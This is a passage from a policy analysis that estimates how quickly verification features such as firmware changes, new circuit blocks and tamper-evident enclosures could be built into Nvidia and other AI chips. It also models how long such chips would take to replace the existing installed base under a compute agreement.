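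### What a failed first chip adds

The central cases use Wang's formula for the expected delivery time:

expected time = base time + chance of a respin × length of the respin

The base time for the new block is 19.2 months. Siemens' survey suggests a 95% chance of a respin, and each respin takes five months, so the expected time is 19.2 + 0.95 × 5, or about 24 months. An 80% chance would give about 23 months, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact chance of a respin.

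A crash program would have a 5% chance of finishing in 19 months, without a respin. If each corrected version then had a 30% chance of failing, the program would have about a 66% chance of needing exactly one respin and taking 24 months, and a 20% chance of needing two and taking 29. Allowing for repeated failures raises the expected time from 24 months to 26.

Losing priority at the factory would add more time, roughly five months on average, because each pass would take about 2.6 months longer and most programs need two. For a metal-layer change, a respin would take about 3.8 months at top priority. The assumed chance of needing one is only 30%, because most of the chip has already been tested in use, so this risk adds 1.1 months to the expected time.

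A broken enclosure could delay a program much longer than a faulty chip could. If the first enclosure has a 50% chance of failing and a replacement takes two years, the expected delay is 12 months, which raises the central case for strong tamper protection from 54 months to 66. If five teams worked in parallel and their enclosures failed independently, the chance that all five failed would be about 3%, and the expected delay would be less than a month. Real teams would make some of the same mistakes, so working in parallel would reduce the delay by less than this.

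### Which Nvidia designs are still open?

A new block also has to be added to a chip's design before tape-out, so the schedule depends on Nvidia's product calendar as well as on engineering.

It is too late to add a circuit block to Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. Shilov reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2025 that Rubin's chips were already in the factory. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chip sales, found that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin revenue by the end of its July 2026 quarter. Rubin brought in $20 billion the following quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia therefore took about a year to go from tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the factory, to substantial sales. Engineers can still change Rubin's firmware, and could change its wiring in a later version.

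Rubin Ultra is due in 2027. If it follows the same pattern, its processors have taped out or soon will, so it is probably too late to add new blocks to them too. Nvidia's plans for the rest of the product were still changing in mid-2026. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, described a switch to a simpler package because of manufacturing concerns. A week later, James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, relayed an analyst firm's report that circuit-board problems had delayed the new rack.

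This suggests that a verification program could still add a part to a board or rack after the processor design is final. But it also shows that boards can cause long delays, even for Nvidia. An enclosure with its own cooling and sensors could face similar delays.

Feynman is the first Nvidia generation to which a new block might still be added. Nvidia's March 2026 roadmap schedules it for 2028, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'*, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen 'Feynman' GPUs to be built with TSMC's 1.6 nm A16* narrows this to the second half of the year. In November 2026, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said in Nvidia's results that "our roadmap is on track".

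Nvidia doesn't appear to have announced Feynman's tape-out. If the chip needs a year from tape-out to sales, as Rubin did, tape-out would fall between July and December 2027. It may come earlier, because TrendForce (2025) expected production on TSMC's new A16 process to start growing in the second half of 2027, leaving about a year to improve the yield, and heise online's *Nvidia to become TSMC's first customer for A16 technology* suggested samples might ship in 2027.

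A program that started in January 2027 could have a new block ready for tape-out at the beginning of August in the floor case, just in time for a Feynman tape-out in the second half of the year. In the central case, the block would be ready in January 2028 and would probably miss that tape-out. Nvidia aims for a new architecture every year, so missing the deadline by a month could mean waiting a year for the next chip, which would go on sale in late 2029.

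Nvidia could delay Feynman, but it would want a lot of compensation, since its data-center business brought in $107.6 billion in one quarter. Reserving space and connections for the block now might be cheaper. Feynman will stack several smaller chips, so Nvidia might also be able to put the block on one that tapes out later than the main processor.

With these waits included, the calendar looks like this:

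| Path | Floor | Central | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware only | March 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| Metal-layer change to Rubin or Rubin Ultra | August 2027 | March 2028 | April 2029 |
| New block | Late 2028, in Feynman | Late 2029, in the next generation | 2031 |
| New silicon with strong tamper protection | February 2029 | July 2031 | January 2035 |

The late 2029 date for a new block roughly matches the three years from design to rollout that Petrie and Aarne give, in a footnote, for a major change to Nvidia's architecture. The last row assumes a separate guarantee processor, which wouldn't have to wait for Nvidia's next chip. Building the protection into the AI chip itself could add up to a year.

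A metal-layer change that arrived in March 2028 would have only a few months before Feynman began to replace the chips it was made for. It would be worth the effort mainly if Feynman had the same feature. In the slow case, the change would arrive after Feynman and be of little use.

### How quickly would new chips take over?

If the total computing power of AI chips doubles every *D* months and nobody retires old ones, the share made since launch after *t* months is:

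share = 1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*D*</sup>

If total computing power doubled every 10 months, new chips would supply about 56% of it after one year, 81% after two and 92% after three. That rate matches Epoch AI's older estimate that the combined computing power of Nvidia chips had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the latest figure, which is slightly faster. It finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. This measures new sales, but if sales grow by a steady factor for long enough, the installed base grows by the same factor. Ignoring retired chips is also reasonable for now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expects retirements to have only a small effect, because the last two years of shipments make up most of the installed base.

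| What happens after launch | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total doubles every 7 months | 70% | 91% | 97% | 1.9 years |
| Total doubles every 9 months | 60% | 84% | 94% | 2.5 years |
| Total doubles every 10 months | 56% | 81% | 92% | 2.8 years |
| Total doubles every 24 months | 29% | 50% | 65% | 6.6 years |
| Sales stop growing at launch | 48% | 65% | 73% | 9.8 years |

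The seven-month row uses an Epoch AI estimate from early 2026, which now looks too fast. Nvidia's forecast supports a doubling time closer to nine months. The company expects revenue to grow 75% in the fiscal year ending January 2028 (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. If that trend continues, the computing power sold would grow by a factor of 2.6 (1.75 × 1.49) that year.

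At the nine-month rate, a new block launched in late 2029 would reach 90% in spring 2032, a little over five years after the decision. That falls within Petrie and Aarne's range of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Strong tamper protection would reach 90% in early 2034. But 90% may not be enough for an agreement, and reaching 99% would take five years from launch instead of two and a half.

The formula also assumes that every new chip has the feature from launch day, but a new generation takes time to replace the old one in production. For example, Rubin's $20 billion was less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue that quarter. Buyers then need time to install the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers delays of one or two quarters between sale and use.

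Other chipmakers would have to take part. Nvidia's share of the total was a little over 60% in early 2026. If only Nvidia's chips had the feature and its share stayed the same, coverage would be about 50% after two years and could never get much above 60%. Shipments of Google's chips are growing especially quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google processors with the computing power of about two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before.

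Sales growth could slow for financial reasons, because annual spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion. An agreement limiting the size of training runs could slow it further, because AI companies might order fewer chips. Old chips would then make up a large share of the total for much longer. An agreement that stopped chip sales altogether would leave coverage where it was when sales stopped.

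### Why old chips still matter

Under these assumptions, just as many old chips are in use three years after launch as on launch day, even though their percentage of the total falls. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Growth of 2.5 times a year would bring that to about 50 million by the end of 2026, enough for roughly 17,000 simultaneous training runs, each using 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 100 days. At that rate, each year of delay before launch multiplies the computing power without the feature by 2.5.

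Petrie and Aarne use a less demanding test. They estimate that replacement takes 2.7 to 3.9 years, counting an old generation of chips as replaced once it is no longer useful for the most advanced AI development. Old chips lose that usefulness because developers keep training larger models. An agreement that capped training would stop this growth, so a chip that could help break the cap in 2029 could still do so in 2035, and better algorithms might make it even more useful for that purpose.

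Old chips can also be spread across many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state breaking an agreement might distribute its training this way, so inspectors may have to monitor data centers with as few as 5,000 chips.

Chips would also be replaced faster in some countries than in others. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Export controls limit which new Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, and Huawei's chips would not include a feature built into Feynman. China could therefore hold a large stock of unmodified chips long after American data centers had replaced theirs.

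The alternative is to retrofit old chips. Published estimates are under two years to design and test one version of FlexHEG, and one to three years to produce a tamper-evident enclosure that is ready to deploy. If the retrofit were ready in January 2029, installers would have to fit it to old chips with about six times the total computing power of those that exist today.
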